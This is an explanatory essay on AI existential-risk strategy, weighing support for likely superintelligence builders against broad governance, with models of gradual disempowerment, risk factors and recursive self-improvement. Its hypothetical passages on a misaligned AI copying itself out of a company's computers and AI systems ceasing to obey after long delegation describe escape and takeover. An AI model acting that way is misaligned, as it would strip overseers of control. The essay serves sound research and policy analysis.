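# Reducing existential risk from AI: focusing on the likely builders of superintelligence or on broad governance

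## The two strategies and the views of AI behind them

People who want to prevent artificial intelligence (AI) from causing a global catastrophe disagree about where to put most of their limited money and time. The developer-focused strategy is to help the few companies and state projects most likely to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The broad governance strategy is to support institutions, outside expertise, resilience and international cooperation, which would be useful under many kinds of AI development. The two strategies overlap, since a law that requires AI companies to test their models belongs partly to each.

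Existential risks are risks of human extinction or of another permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This definition follows the philosopher Toby Ord and includes a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow, even if everyone survived it. Much technical work on these risks concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. An aligned system can still be harmful, because the people directing it may have bad aims.

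### Dafoe's three perspectives

In *AI Governance* (2020), the political scientist Allan Dafoe treated the choice of strategy as depending on what advanced AI will be like. At the time, he directed the Centre for the Governance of AI at the University of Oxford and was writing mainly for longtermists, people who give great weight to humanity's distant future. Many of them had come to the subject through a single scenario, and Dafoe wanted them to prepare for more conventional ones too.

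He called the outlook behind that scenario the superintelligence perspective. Its central danger is one or a few AI agents, systems that pursue goals, with abilities far beyond any human's. The usual example is philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which examines how a single system might become so capable that nobody could stop it from pursuing goals its makers never meant to give it. Dafoe thought this perspective most useful for a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from modest to overwhelming ability in a short time. That could happen through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI.

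The superintelligence perspective raises political problems as well as technical ones. Developers who believe the winner will take everything have reason to cut corners on safety, and a developer who succeeds must still settle who controls the system and who shares in its benefits. In a note to the version of the essay at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Dafoe cited Ord's personal judgment that the chance of existential catastrophe within a century is 1 in 10 from unaligned AI and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. Dafoe's reservation was that AI could pose an existential risk even without a superintelligent agent, though such an agent would be enough to create one.

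People who hold the ecology perspective expect many AI systems to interact across the world, some of them agents and others more like services or corporations. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a version based on services. Drexler reasoned that if AI gradually automates all human tasks, it will also automate the tasks involved in AI research. AI would then improve recursively, but across a whole industry of tools and development systems rather than inside one machine. A translation service, for example, might draw on superhuman knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology but only translate text. Agents would be one product among many, and customers could choose whether to order them. Drexler did not think this world would be safe, because the same services could empower malicious people or help someone build a dangerous agent.

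Some parts of the services picture have held up better than others. The main complaint in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (CAIS stands for "comprehensive AI services") is that Drexler overlooked foundation models, large models trained once on broad data and then adapted to many uses. His report had left the impression that engineers would train a separate model for each task. In *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler granted that language models had "diverged far from anything I'd anticipated", though he thought the abstract account still fitted. In January 2026, in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he pointed out that systems assembled from many components had become dominant. Both sides have a point, but the complaint about foundation models matters for strategy because, if thousands of services run on a few such models, a world that looks like an ecology may still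 depend on a small number of developers.

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson imagined a stranger ecology of "ems", software emulations of human brains that reproduce by exact copying and work most of the time for near-subsistence wages. Humans live comfortably on the margins of em society. But Dafoe stressed that machines have displaced humans from the economy in this scenario, and that nobody could say when superintelligence took over.

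The general-purpose technology perspective is the most familiar of the three, and Dafoe considered it the closest to the views of most economists and policy analysts. In this view, AI resembles steam power, electricity or computers. Dafoe (2022), in *AI Governance*, a chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, defined a general-purpose technology as one that provides a valuable input to many processes and makes important complementary inventions possible. Electricity changed factories, homes and cities through many separate uses, which didn't require any single generator to be especially powerful. Ordinary AI could likewise reduce workers' share of income, make surveillance cheaper for authoritarian governments, concentrate markets and undermine nuclear stability. The early versions of a general-purpose technology often look harmless, as the first cumbersome printing presses and slow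 railways did.

A person can hold all three views at once. Someone who most fears a superintelligent agent still has reason to study AI as a general-purpose technology, because economics and geopolitics will shape the world in which the agent appears. By 2022 Dafoe had rearranged the scheme, describing AI as a general-purpose technology, an information technology and an intelligence technology, with the later descriptions as special cases of the earlier ones. He discussed alignment and control under the last.

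### From a view of AI to a choice of strategy

Dafoe advises that the more of the risk a person expects to come from a machine agent gaining a decisive strategic advantage, the more sense it makes to concentrate on the cutting edge of AI and on AI safety. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to prevail over all rivals. The case is stronger if the agent would emerge from rapid self-improvement that begins soon. The priority is then to find the groups most likely to "incubate superintelligence" and help them to have the best culture, organisation, safety expertise and infrastructure.

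Other people expect the risk to come from an ecology of systems or from AI's many uses as a general-purpose technology. Dafoe argued that they need to understand safety and governance broadly, and to work with social scientists and policymakers, because existing social systems will probably do much to determine what happens. He thought their estimate of the total risk might be comparably high, but spread over more scenarios, with equally scattered opportunities to reduce it.

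Suppose two people both put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 10 percent. One assigns nine of those percentage points to a runaway agent built by one of five organisations. The other assigns two points to the runaway agent and divides the remaining eight among a nuclear crisis that AI made worse, a surveillance state that nobody can remove, and a long tail of possibilities that are harder to name. They agree on the total risk but have good reason to spend their money differently.

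Whether the conditions hold is a matter of evidence, and informed people do not expect them all to hold or fail together. Dafoe later joined Google DeepMind and co-wrote *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the company's technical approach to severe risks. Shah and colleagues found it plausible that AI matching the top 1 percent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks would exist by 2030, and that automated research could start a runaway feedback loop. But they also assumed that general capabilities would not jump far ahead of the computing power and research effort that go into them. If these beliefs are right, AI could advance very quickly in calendar time and still leave developers a series of intermediate systems to test.

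Dafoe recommended "a broad and diverse portfolio" rather than choosing a side, because he saw value in every perspective and great uncertainty about which dynamics would matter most. He wanted the field to resemble a metropolis with dense connections to computer science, social science and policymaking, rather than an island. He also admitted a drawback of this breadth, which is that someone who gives a little weight to nearly every topic has many more priorities to set than someone who gives most topics none.

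One reader, commenting on the Future of Humanity Institute version, doubted that the portfolio formed a single field, because people steering a Manhattan Project for superintelligence seemed to have little in common with people designing policies to protect equality. Another commenter replied that the work draws on overlapping expertise, and that it was too early to specialise while nobody knew which problems were most pressing. The first reader accepted the advice against early specialisation but was not persuaded by the rest. Dafoe addressed a related worry in the handbook chapter, arguing that the research and policy needed for different kinds of risk often overlap considerably. He urged the field to favour "scalable governance", meaning work on present problems that will also be relevant to extreme ones later.

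### Misuse, accidents and structure

Dafoe's essay relied on an earlier distinction about how technology causes harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, observed that analysts usually sorted the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. In misuse, people use AI unethically. The clearest cases are malicious, such as a criminal using a faked voice for fraud. In an accident, the system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm, where a particular person or engineering team could have acted differently.

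Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structural risk to these, meaning risk that comes from incentives, competition and institutions rather than from one actor's malice or mistake. They identified it by asking whether the danger would have been much smaller if one actor had behaved better. Often it would not, because the situation would have pushed somebody else into the same act. They compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set the snow moving.

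Dafoe later illustrated the idea with the combustion engine, which contributed to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg warfare, strategic bombers and climate change. These effects are hard to trace to any one negligent or malicious person. More careful engineering could have made engines catch fire less often, but it would not have kept armies from putting them in tanks.

A technology and its setting affect each other. AI might help one state locate another's missiles and submarines, which could previously have survived a first strike. In a crisis, the state that felt exposed would be under pressure to escalate early, and war could follow without any AI system malfunctioning or even taking part in the fighting. The setting can also make AI itself more dangerous. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cited the fatal 2018 crash of an Uber self-driving car. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough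 to brake, contrary to early commentary that blamed its vision system. They also found that engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. The engineers felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering whether to cut their unit.

The Uber crash also shows why the three labels are hard to separate. It was an accident, the engineers made a reckless decision, and commercial incentives encouraged them to make it. The AI researcher David Krueger made this objection in *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), where "x-risk" means existential risk. Krueger thought "accident" excuses developers who should have known better, while "misuse" suggests a villain, although almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Many people are willing to accept some risk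 to everyone for a large benefit to themselves. He concluded that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural.

Several readers defended the older terms. One noted that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" can suggest that nobody did wrong. Krueger's figure of speech about a large majority also has a problem. Jess Whittlestone and a co-author had already argued in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* that structure is a perspective one can take on any risk, so it makes little sense to ask what proportion of the risk is structural. The co-author later commented that malice, incompetence and incentives can all cause harm, often together.

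The distinction is still useful for finding remedies. Shah and colleagues grouped AI risks by the countermeasures they call for, into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and said that these areas overlap. If a misaligned AI recruited a criminal to help it copy itself out of a company's computers, the company would need its defences against both misuse and misalignment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses similar categories (misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks) and also warns that a risk may fall under several of them. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of the software tools that agents operate, uses the same four categories as Shah and colleagues.

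Shah and colleagues left structural risks out of their plan because these often require new norms or institutions and are much harder for an AI developer to address. This matters for the choice of strategy because even a very conscientious developer has limited power over the competition around it. However, Shah and colleagues expected some of their technical work to help with structural problems too. For instance, regulators could demand more of AI companies if the companies knew how to train a model to follow a loosely worded standard.

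### What AI will be like, where the risk lies, and where effort helps

People debating the two strategies often conflate three questions: what AI will be like, where the risk lies, and where extra effort would do the most good. Answering one does not settle the others.

Someone can expect superintelligence without expecting a single dominant agent. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra on a "vast population of superhuman AI agents" that would invent new technologies far faster than humans could. Her forecast combines the extreme abilities of the superintelligence perspective with the many agents of the ecology perspective. People who expect superintelligence can also disagree about what makes it dangerous. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, took artificial superintelligence (ASI) seriously but saw the fundamental danger in the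 power it would confer and in easier access to dangerous technologies, rather than in a rogue system. On this view, even a perfectly obedient superintelligence could be catastrophic. Nielsen also feared that much well-meant alignment work speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities.

Where the next grant or year of work would achieve most depends on more than where the risk lies. A person who attributes nearly all the risk to one future agent might still fund diplomacy, because rivalry between states is an existential risk factor, a condition that raises existential risk without itself being the catastrophe. Conversely, a person who fears a race among companies might decide that the easiest way to slow it is to persuade the companies' own staff to agree on common safety standards. The best choice also depends on what other people are already doing, because a field with many researchers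 may gain little from one more, even if its problem is the most serious.

In the conditional claim, Dafoe infers where effort should go from where the risk lies. The developer-focused half of the claim follows only if outsiders can tell in advance which groups are likely to build superintelligence and have some means of changing what those groups do.

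## Sudden catastrophe, accumulated damage and risk factors

The choice between the strategies also depends on how a catastrophe would unfold. It could begin with a single system and move too fast for outsiders to respond, or it could build up over decades from many systems controlled by many different actors.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), defines two hypotheses. Under the decisive hypothesis, the existential risk from artificial superintelligence is the possibility of "abrupt large-scale events" that cause human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. Under the accumulative hypothesis, existential risks from AI result from the "build-up of a series of smaller, lower-severity disruptions", which weaken society's resilience until "a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

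On the decisive path, one superintelligent system causes the harm, reaches nearly every part of society and becomes more powerful with each step. Kasirzadeh's example is Bostrom's thought experiment about a system told to make as many paperclips as possible. It acquires computers, which make it better at acquiring factories and power grids, and nothing limits its growth the way scarce prey limits a population of predators. On the accumulative path, many AI systems each disturb part of society. The disturbances spread between sectors, make one another worse and leave society less able to correct itself. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which countless emissions that seem minor alone add up to a large and possibly irreversible effect.

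The definitions differ in both how fast the harm happens and what sort of AI causes it, so some possibilities fall between them. For example, many superintelligent systems could slowly undermine human control, or an AI that is superhuman only at biology or hacking could start a sudden disaster.

### The "perfect storm MISTER" scenario

Kasirzadeh illustrated the accumulative hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040, called "the perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

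By 2040, AI assistants and internet-connected appliances run much of daily life. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and people struggle to tell genuine documents from forgeries. Criminals break into household devices and link them into networks that can attack power grids. Small laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Democracies have adopted the surveillance once typical of authoritarian states, so citizens censor themselves, and profiling systems discriminate against some of them. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. The richest 0.1 percent control over 70 percent of global wealth, and the world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs.

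The trigger is an AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents. Billions of people lose power, and financial markets, already destabilised by AI, collapse. Protests and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order. Small faults in the AI systems behind healthcare and communications turn into large ones. Governments preoccupied with their own emergencies cannot organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may fall too far to recover.

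No step in this chain requires a superintelligent agent, but Kasirzadeh assigned no probabilities to the steps. To the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms, she replied that the complexity was a reason to build better monitoring and to simulate how harms combine. Her reply is more a proposal for research than a rebuttal, because she left open where the critical thresholds lie and how anyone would recognise one in time.

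Her governance recommendations support parts of both strategies. For decisive risks she recommended centralised control similar to nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring of advanced AI development, strict protocols for developers and a coordinated emergency response. For accumulative risks she wanted a network of oversight bodies, each watching one sector and sharing data with the others, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. She proposed combining the two approaches in a tiered framework, and thought researchers should study compounding social harms as seriously as the failures of a superintelligence.

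### Losing influence without a takeover

In Kasirzadeh's scenario civilisation breaks down, but it could also keep running smoothly while people lose their say in it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen without a sudden jump in AI capabilities and without any AI plotting to seize power. They reasoned that economies, cultures and states serve human needs tolerably well partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but more because these systems have never been able to run without human work and thought. If AI does both more cheaply, that second reason disappears.

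The economy is the simplest case. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), and payments for labour about 60 percent. Businesses supply goods such as coffee because people earn wages to buy them. If AI replaced most workers, wages would no longer be the main way money reached households. Firms that kept humans in charge of investment and purchasing would fall behind firms that did not, and people would stop training for jobs they expected to lose. Kulveit and colleagues drew on Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's idea of a "production web" of automated companies that deal mostly with one another and have no commercial reason to protect human wellbeing. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI, describes a milder version, in which teams of humans and AI produce work that reflects human values less well but still outcompete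 purely human teams.

Culture has had a similar safeguard. Ideas have needed human minds to spread, so an idea that ruined the communities holding it usually disappeared with them. AI systems that write, share and consume culture could remove this safeguard. A small early example is "Sydney", a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted its outbursts online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and models from other companies now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting.

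States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. Even a totalitarian ruler needs police officers who will obey. Kulveit and colleagues pointed to countries that live on oil revenue. In these countries, rulers can buy the loyalty of elites and the army, and ordinary citizens have less leverage because the state doesn't need their taxes. AI could make many governments similarly independent of their citizens, and also give them better surveillance and automated forces that do not refuse orders.

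Kulveit and colleagues distinguished relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are today but control a shrinking share of what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford land, energy and food because AI-run businesses can pay more. Kulveit and colleagues thought even relative disempowerment would be an enormous loss of potential, since humanity could no longer direct resources towards ends it chose.

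A government could respond to a struggling economy by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. This would keep people fed, but citizens would then depend on the state at the same time as the state stopped depending on them. Companies would also spend some of their profits on shaping policy and public opinion in favour of further automation.

Most of the proposed remedies involve action outside the AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues suggested measuring AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue, and giving people AI delegates to represent their interests. They expected limits on AI to be stopgaps, because countries that gave up its economic benefits could lose ground to countries that did not. They acknowledged that nobody had a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. *Dimensional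 Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise places much of the work after AI is developed, in managing how society adopts it and meeting people's economic needs.

### Would people let it happen?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson found the argument for gradual disempowerment convincing only when it relied on misaligned AI or on a few people gaining power over everyone else. He argued that if human labour became worthless, people who owned capital would still receive income from it, and aligned AI could invest it for them. Human customers would still decide which cultural products sold. The few dozen people running the leading states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and Davidson saw no good reason for them to ignore the answer. He guessed that all humans losing power despite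 aligned AI was about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

But owning today's wealth may not be enough. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, gave the example of the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land and had the political connections but mostly missed out on the new source of wealth. Kulveit replied to Davidson that property rights depend on a state willing to enforce them, and that culture shapes what customers want. He also doubted that formal power would keep translating into real power. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but the King has very little say over the money. But English and French kings lost much of their power through rebellion and execution, which resembles a takeover more than a slow drift.

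Part of the dispute is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit used it to mean AI that does roughly what its developer wants. Such a system could serve a ministry or a corporation that no longer served anyone else. Davidson thought even this level of alignment would make gradual disempowerment much less worrying than AI that seeks power.

Davidson also argued that people could deal with gradual problems as they emerged, with AI's help, whereas a coup or an AI takeover might be over before anyone could respond. That is a good reason to do the urgent work first, but leaving gradual problems for later is safe only while people keep enough influence to act on what they learn. Kulveit and colleagues feared that the usual means of correcting course would gradually weaken. Even so, Duvenaud thought that work on a sudden betrayal by AI was still underfunded and that gradual disempowerment was much less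 "shovel-ready" as a field.

Davidson tried to construct the best version of the argument and found it more convincing than expected. In it, about 20 frontier companies compete for customers who prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant dangers, and people adopt ideologies that justify handing over more control. The claim that everyone would lose power, including heads of state and owners of AI companies, is still the weakest part of the case. The claim that most people would lose power is much stronger, and Davidson accepted it as a real risk. If a small elite's rule became permanent, that too could be an existential catastrophe.

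Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complained instead that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes societies sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. In both accounts feedback loops only make matters worse, while real societies notice what is happening, argue about it and organise. This is somewhat unfair. Kasirzadeh allowed for partial recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discussed protest, though they feared that AI surveillance would let states predict and suppress it. But Jedlička is right that neither account explains well why people would fail to resist early on, when they still had jobs and votes.

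Resistance would not necessarily make the future safe. Jedlička gave the example of a bank that fails because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. People who expect advanced AI to displace them could likewise start a serious social conflict before the technology arrives.

### Three hard cases

A catastrophe is existential only if the loss is permanent, however quickly or slowly it comes. *What is existential security?* counts a collapse or a dystopia only if it is "unrecoverable". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats humanity as disempowered only if the surviving humans have lost meaningful influence over civilisation and have no realistic means of getting it back.

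If companies and governments handed decisions to AI for thirty years and the AI systems then stopped obeying within a week, the takeover would be sudden, but decades of delegation would have made it possible. The loss of control would be permanent if the systems could keep people from retaking the power grids, factories and weapons. Whether this would require superintelligence depends on how much people had already handed over, because an AI that had to seize an army would need far greater abilities than one that already ran it.

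*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity has been resilient in the past because it has many parts that fail for unrelated reasons. If most institutions ran on a few foundation models, a single fault or betrayal could affect them all. Both the companies that made those models and the institutions that adopted them would have had chances to prevent the disaster.

A stable worldwide dictatorship is also hard to classify. It could begin with an overnight coup or a long decline of democracy, and it need not involve a collapse. It is harder to say whether it would last. If people had a 1 percent chance of overthrowing the regime each year, it would have about a 37 percent chance of surviving for a century and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving for a millennium. A permanent dictatorship would have to keep the annual chance of its fall extremely close to zero. Past dictators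 needed human police and soldiers, who could refuse orders or join a coup. AI well short of superintelligence might replace many of them. But surviving every succession, plot and new invention for thousands of years would be much harder, and it is easier to see how a regime could do that with superintelligence than without it.

Suppose events like those in the MISTER scenario kill a billion people and bring down most governments, but the survivors rebuild within two centuries. This would be among the worst events in history, but not an existential catastrophe. Kasirzadeh considered the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replied that the modern world is far more interconnected, as Covid-19 showed when it disrupted economies everywhere.

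Interconnection explains why a collapse would spread, but the collapse would be permanent only if something prevented recovery. Ord noted in *The Precipice Revisited* that Covid was not an existential risk, and that scientists had several vaccines ready within a year. A hostile superintelligence could prevent recovery, and so could a second disaster that struck while the survivors were still weak.

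### Existential risk factors

An event that humanity survives can still be an existential risk factor if it makes a later catastrophe more likely. The online reference entry *existential risk factor* calls the opposite, something that makes such a catastrophe less likely, an "existential security factor". Dafoe compared risk factors to smoking, since policies that reduce smoking can do more against cancer than investment in chemotherapy.

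Conflict between great powers is a common example. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* gives a best guess of 0.05 to 2 percent for the chance that war directly causes an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. That range excludes indirect effects. A serious crisis between the United States and China could end their cooperation on AI safety and push both to deploy military AI before testing it properly. It might also reduce some dangers, for instance if the rivals invested more in defensive technology, so even the direction of the overall effect is uncertain.

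An example with invented numbers shows how much an indirect cause could matter. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance of a great-power crisis. The chance of an existential catastrophe is 20 percent if the crisis happens and 8 percent if it does not. The total risk is the average of the two, weighted by how likely each situation is:

(0.30 × 0.20) + (0.70 × 0.08) = 0.060 + 0.056 = 0.116, or 11.6 percent.

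If diplomats halved the chance of a crisis, the total risk would be (0.15 × 0.20) + (0.85 × 0.08), or 9.8 percent. If AI safety researchers instead cut both conditional risks by 15 percent, from 20 to 17 percent and from 8 to 6.8 percent, and the chance of a crisis stayed the same, the total would be about 9.9 percent. The diplomats would reduce the risk slightly more in this example, which shows that an indirect cause such as a crisis can matter as much as a direct one, even though it is never itself the catastrophe.

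The result depends on inputs that people who have studied them disagree about. *Can a war cause human extinction?* quotes Stephen Clare's estimate of about a 45 percent chance of direct conflict between great powers this century. A crisis short of war would be even more likely. The table shows the result if the chance of a crisis is 45 percent, and the result if a crisis raises the risk of catastrophe to only 12 percent.

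| Inputs | Total risk at the start | After halving the chance of a crisis | After cutting both conditional risks by 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 11.6% | 9.8% | 9.9% |
| Chance of a crisis is 45% | 13.4% | 10.7% | 11.4% |
| Risk in a crisis is 12% | 9.2% | 8.6% | 7.8% |

Diplomacy reduces risk more than safety work does when crises are likely and make catastrophe much more probable, but less when most of the risk would exist without a crisis. Neither comparison includes cost, and halving the chance of a great-power crisis may be far harder than reducing the conditional risks by 15 percent. If the same money could lower the chance of a crisis only from 30 to 27 percent, the total risk in the original example would fall to about 11.2 percent.

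The calculation also assumes that the crisis itself causes the extra danger. Worlds with more crises might instead be more dangerous because their governments distrust one another, and preventing a particular confrontation would leave that distrust in place. The diplomats would then reduce the risk by less than the 1.8 percentage points in the example.

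## The argument for focusing on likely builders of superintelligence

How much diplomats or safety researchers can achieve depends on where the danger starts. People who favour the developer-focused strategy think that much of it will start inside the organisations that first build superintelligence. Their argument has four premises:

1. Much of the existential risk lies in the first superintelligent systems.
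2. A few identifiable groups will build those systems.
3. Outsiders can make those groups safer.
4. Helping those groups does not add more risk than it removes.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. Someone who is 80 percent confident in each and treats them as independent should be only about 41 percent confident that they all hold. Premises 1 and 2 are about how AI will develop, and the events of 2026 provide a good deal of evidence on both.

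### Why the first systems might be the main danger

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, takes the first premise further than almost anyone. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) starts from the claim that AI progress will not stop at human level. It argues that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, that these would very likely be the wrong ones, and that building it would be lethally dangerous because it would also surpass humans in science, economics and war. MIRI concludes that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, the expected outcome is human extinction.

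MIRI supports the first step with the example of the board game Go, in which AI went within a year from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and engineers can sometimes give an AI ten times as much computing power just by connecting more chips. Human brains cannot grow like that, partly because babies have to fit through the birth canal. The hardware points are stronger than the example of Go, because Go has fixed rules and lets a program learn by playing against itself, while running a company or winning a war gives much slower feedback.

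The claim about wrong goals depends on how well developers can control what they build. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI, Barnett and Scher (2025) wrote that the field has "no robust means to steer and control" the behavior of AI systems. They regard loss of control as the default result of building superintelligence soon, though they also list misuse, war and permanent authoritarian rule among the main risks.

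MIRI accepts the first premise, that the first superintelligent systems are the main danger, but does not adopt the developer-focused strategy. Barnett and Scher rated the risk of losing control as high both if private companies continued under light regulation and if the US government took over development, and they preferred an international halt. Someone can therefore accept the premise and still doubt that anyone can make the builders safe enough.

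Another version of the first premise treats the future as all or nothing. On this view, people either fail to align AI and permanently lose power, or succeed and use AI to solve all their other problems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes this view and rejects it. The argument for focusing on developers can still hold without it, because it requires only that much of the risk lies in the first systems.

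### Recursive self-improvement

The first premise is more plausible if AI advances quickly from human level to superintelligence, because people would then have little time to notice a problem and correct it. The usual reason to expect a quick advance is recursive self-improvement. AI systems find better algorithms, which let them do more research on the same chips and so find still better algorithms. But each further gain also takes more work, because researchers have already made some of the easiest improvements, such as removing duplicated text from training data.

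Economists compare these two forces using a number called r. Suppose that AI does all the research and that the stock of chips stays fixed. Each time the total amount of research ever done doubles, software efficiency (the useful work obtained from each chip) doubles r times. A doubling of efficiency therefore requires total research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), and each successive doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last. Meanwhile, twice the efficiency means that the same chips can do research twice as fast. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed shows that each doubling takes

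2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. At r = 1.2 this is about 0.89, so progress accelerates. At r = 0.8 it is about 1.19, so progress slows down. The table shows how long ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold improvement, would take if the first took six months.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 2.33 | about 1,800 years |
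| 0.8 | 1.19 | 12.3 years |
| 1 | 1.00 | 5 years |
| 1.07 | 0.96 | 4.1 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3.1 years |
| 2.52 | 0.66 | 1.4 years |

A value of r slightly above 1 produces a gentler "intelligence explosion" than the name suggests. But the first doubling might take much less than six months if automation suddenly gave a company the equivalent of many more researchers. If the first doubling took one month, ten doublings at r = 1.07 would take about eight months.

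### Estimates of r and the shortage of computing power

The lowest and highest values in the table are the ends of a 95 percent interval from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026). Tadepalli estimated that AI efficiency on a fixed set of tasks had grown about 2.5-fold a year, while staff numbers at leading AI companies had grown about 2.4-fold. The central estimate of 1.07 is the ratio of the logarithms of these growth rates, 0.92 divided by 0.86. Earlier estimates that Tadepalli collected included 0.83 from computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 from computer vision, and 1.89 from language models.

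These numbers are less reliable than they look. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, found that their estimates fell on both sides of 1 and that their measures of research effort and its results were very imperfect. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, guessed that such an explosion had about a 60 percent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one. One reader objected that half the inputs to an important part of their model were guesses by five employees of AI companies.

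Tadepalli also argued that greater efficiency is not enough, because even a very large number of first-year computing students could not replace one brilliant researcher. AI must also become able to do more kinds of research task, or the tasks left to humans will slow the research as a whole. Efficiency and capability improved fast enough for an explosion in 49 percent of simulations that drew each input from its plausible range. Tadepalli warned against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The result depended mostly on how fast efficiency was improving, the input that researchers disagree about most.

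The simulations left out the main objection to an intelligence explosion, which is that AI research needs experiments and experiments need chips. Even a million AI researchers might not have enough chips to test their ideas. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) studied four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to see how easily extra research labour could replace extra computing power. Labour could replace computing power easily in the main model, but barely at all in a second model that used the same data and allowed for the growing size of the experiments that matter.

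*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Computing could plausibly become a bottleneck, although AI might learn to design smaller and more informative experiments. Even with a bottleneck, progress would continue while companies kept buying chips, but its pace would depend more on how fast factories could make them.

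### What AI was contributing to AI research in late 2026

By late 2026, AI was doing a substantial part of the research at the leading companies. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites Anthropic's own figure that Claude led more than 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used AI most increased their spending on coding agents from about $1,000 a day in early summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. The spending reflects how much the researchers valued the agents, but doesn't measure how much the agents sped up their work.

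The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But the estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check its reasoning.

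An explosion requires research to keep accelerating. If Anthropic continued at a steady two times its old pace, superintelligence would arrive sooner, but without an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the acceleration would sustain itself only if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. The index is a scale that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks.

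Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that AI made them four times as productive. The models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit of AI was unclear, so a fourfold gain comes to about 9 percent per point. They thought that the engineers had probably overestimated the gain. They concluded that the acceleration was not yet self-sustaining but that the feedback was getting stronger. They also warned that AI might improve rapidly at coding, mathematics and optimising algorithms, where answers are easy to check, without improving as fast at messier work. An acceleration confined to easily checked work would not necessarily produce superintelligence.

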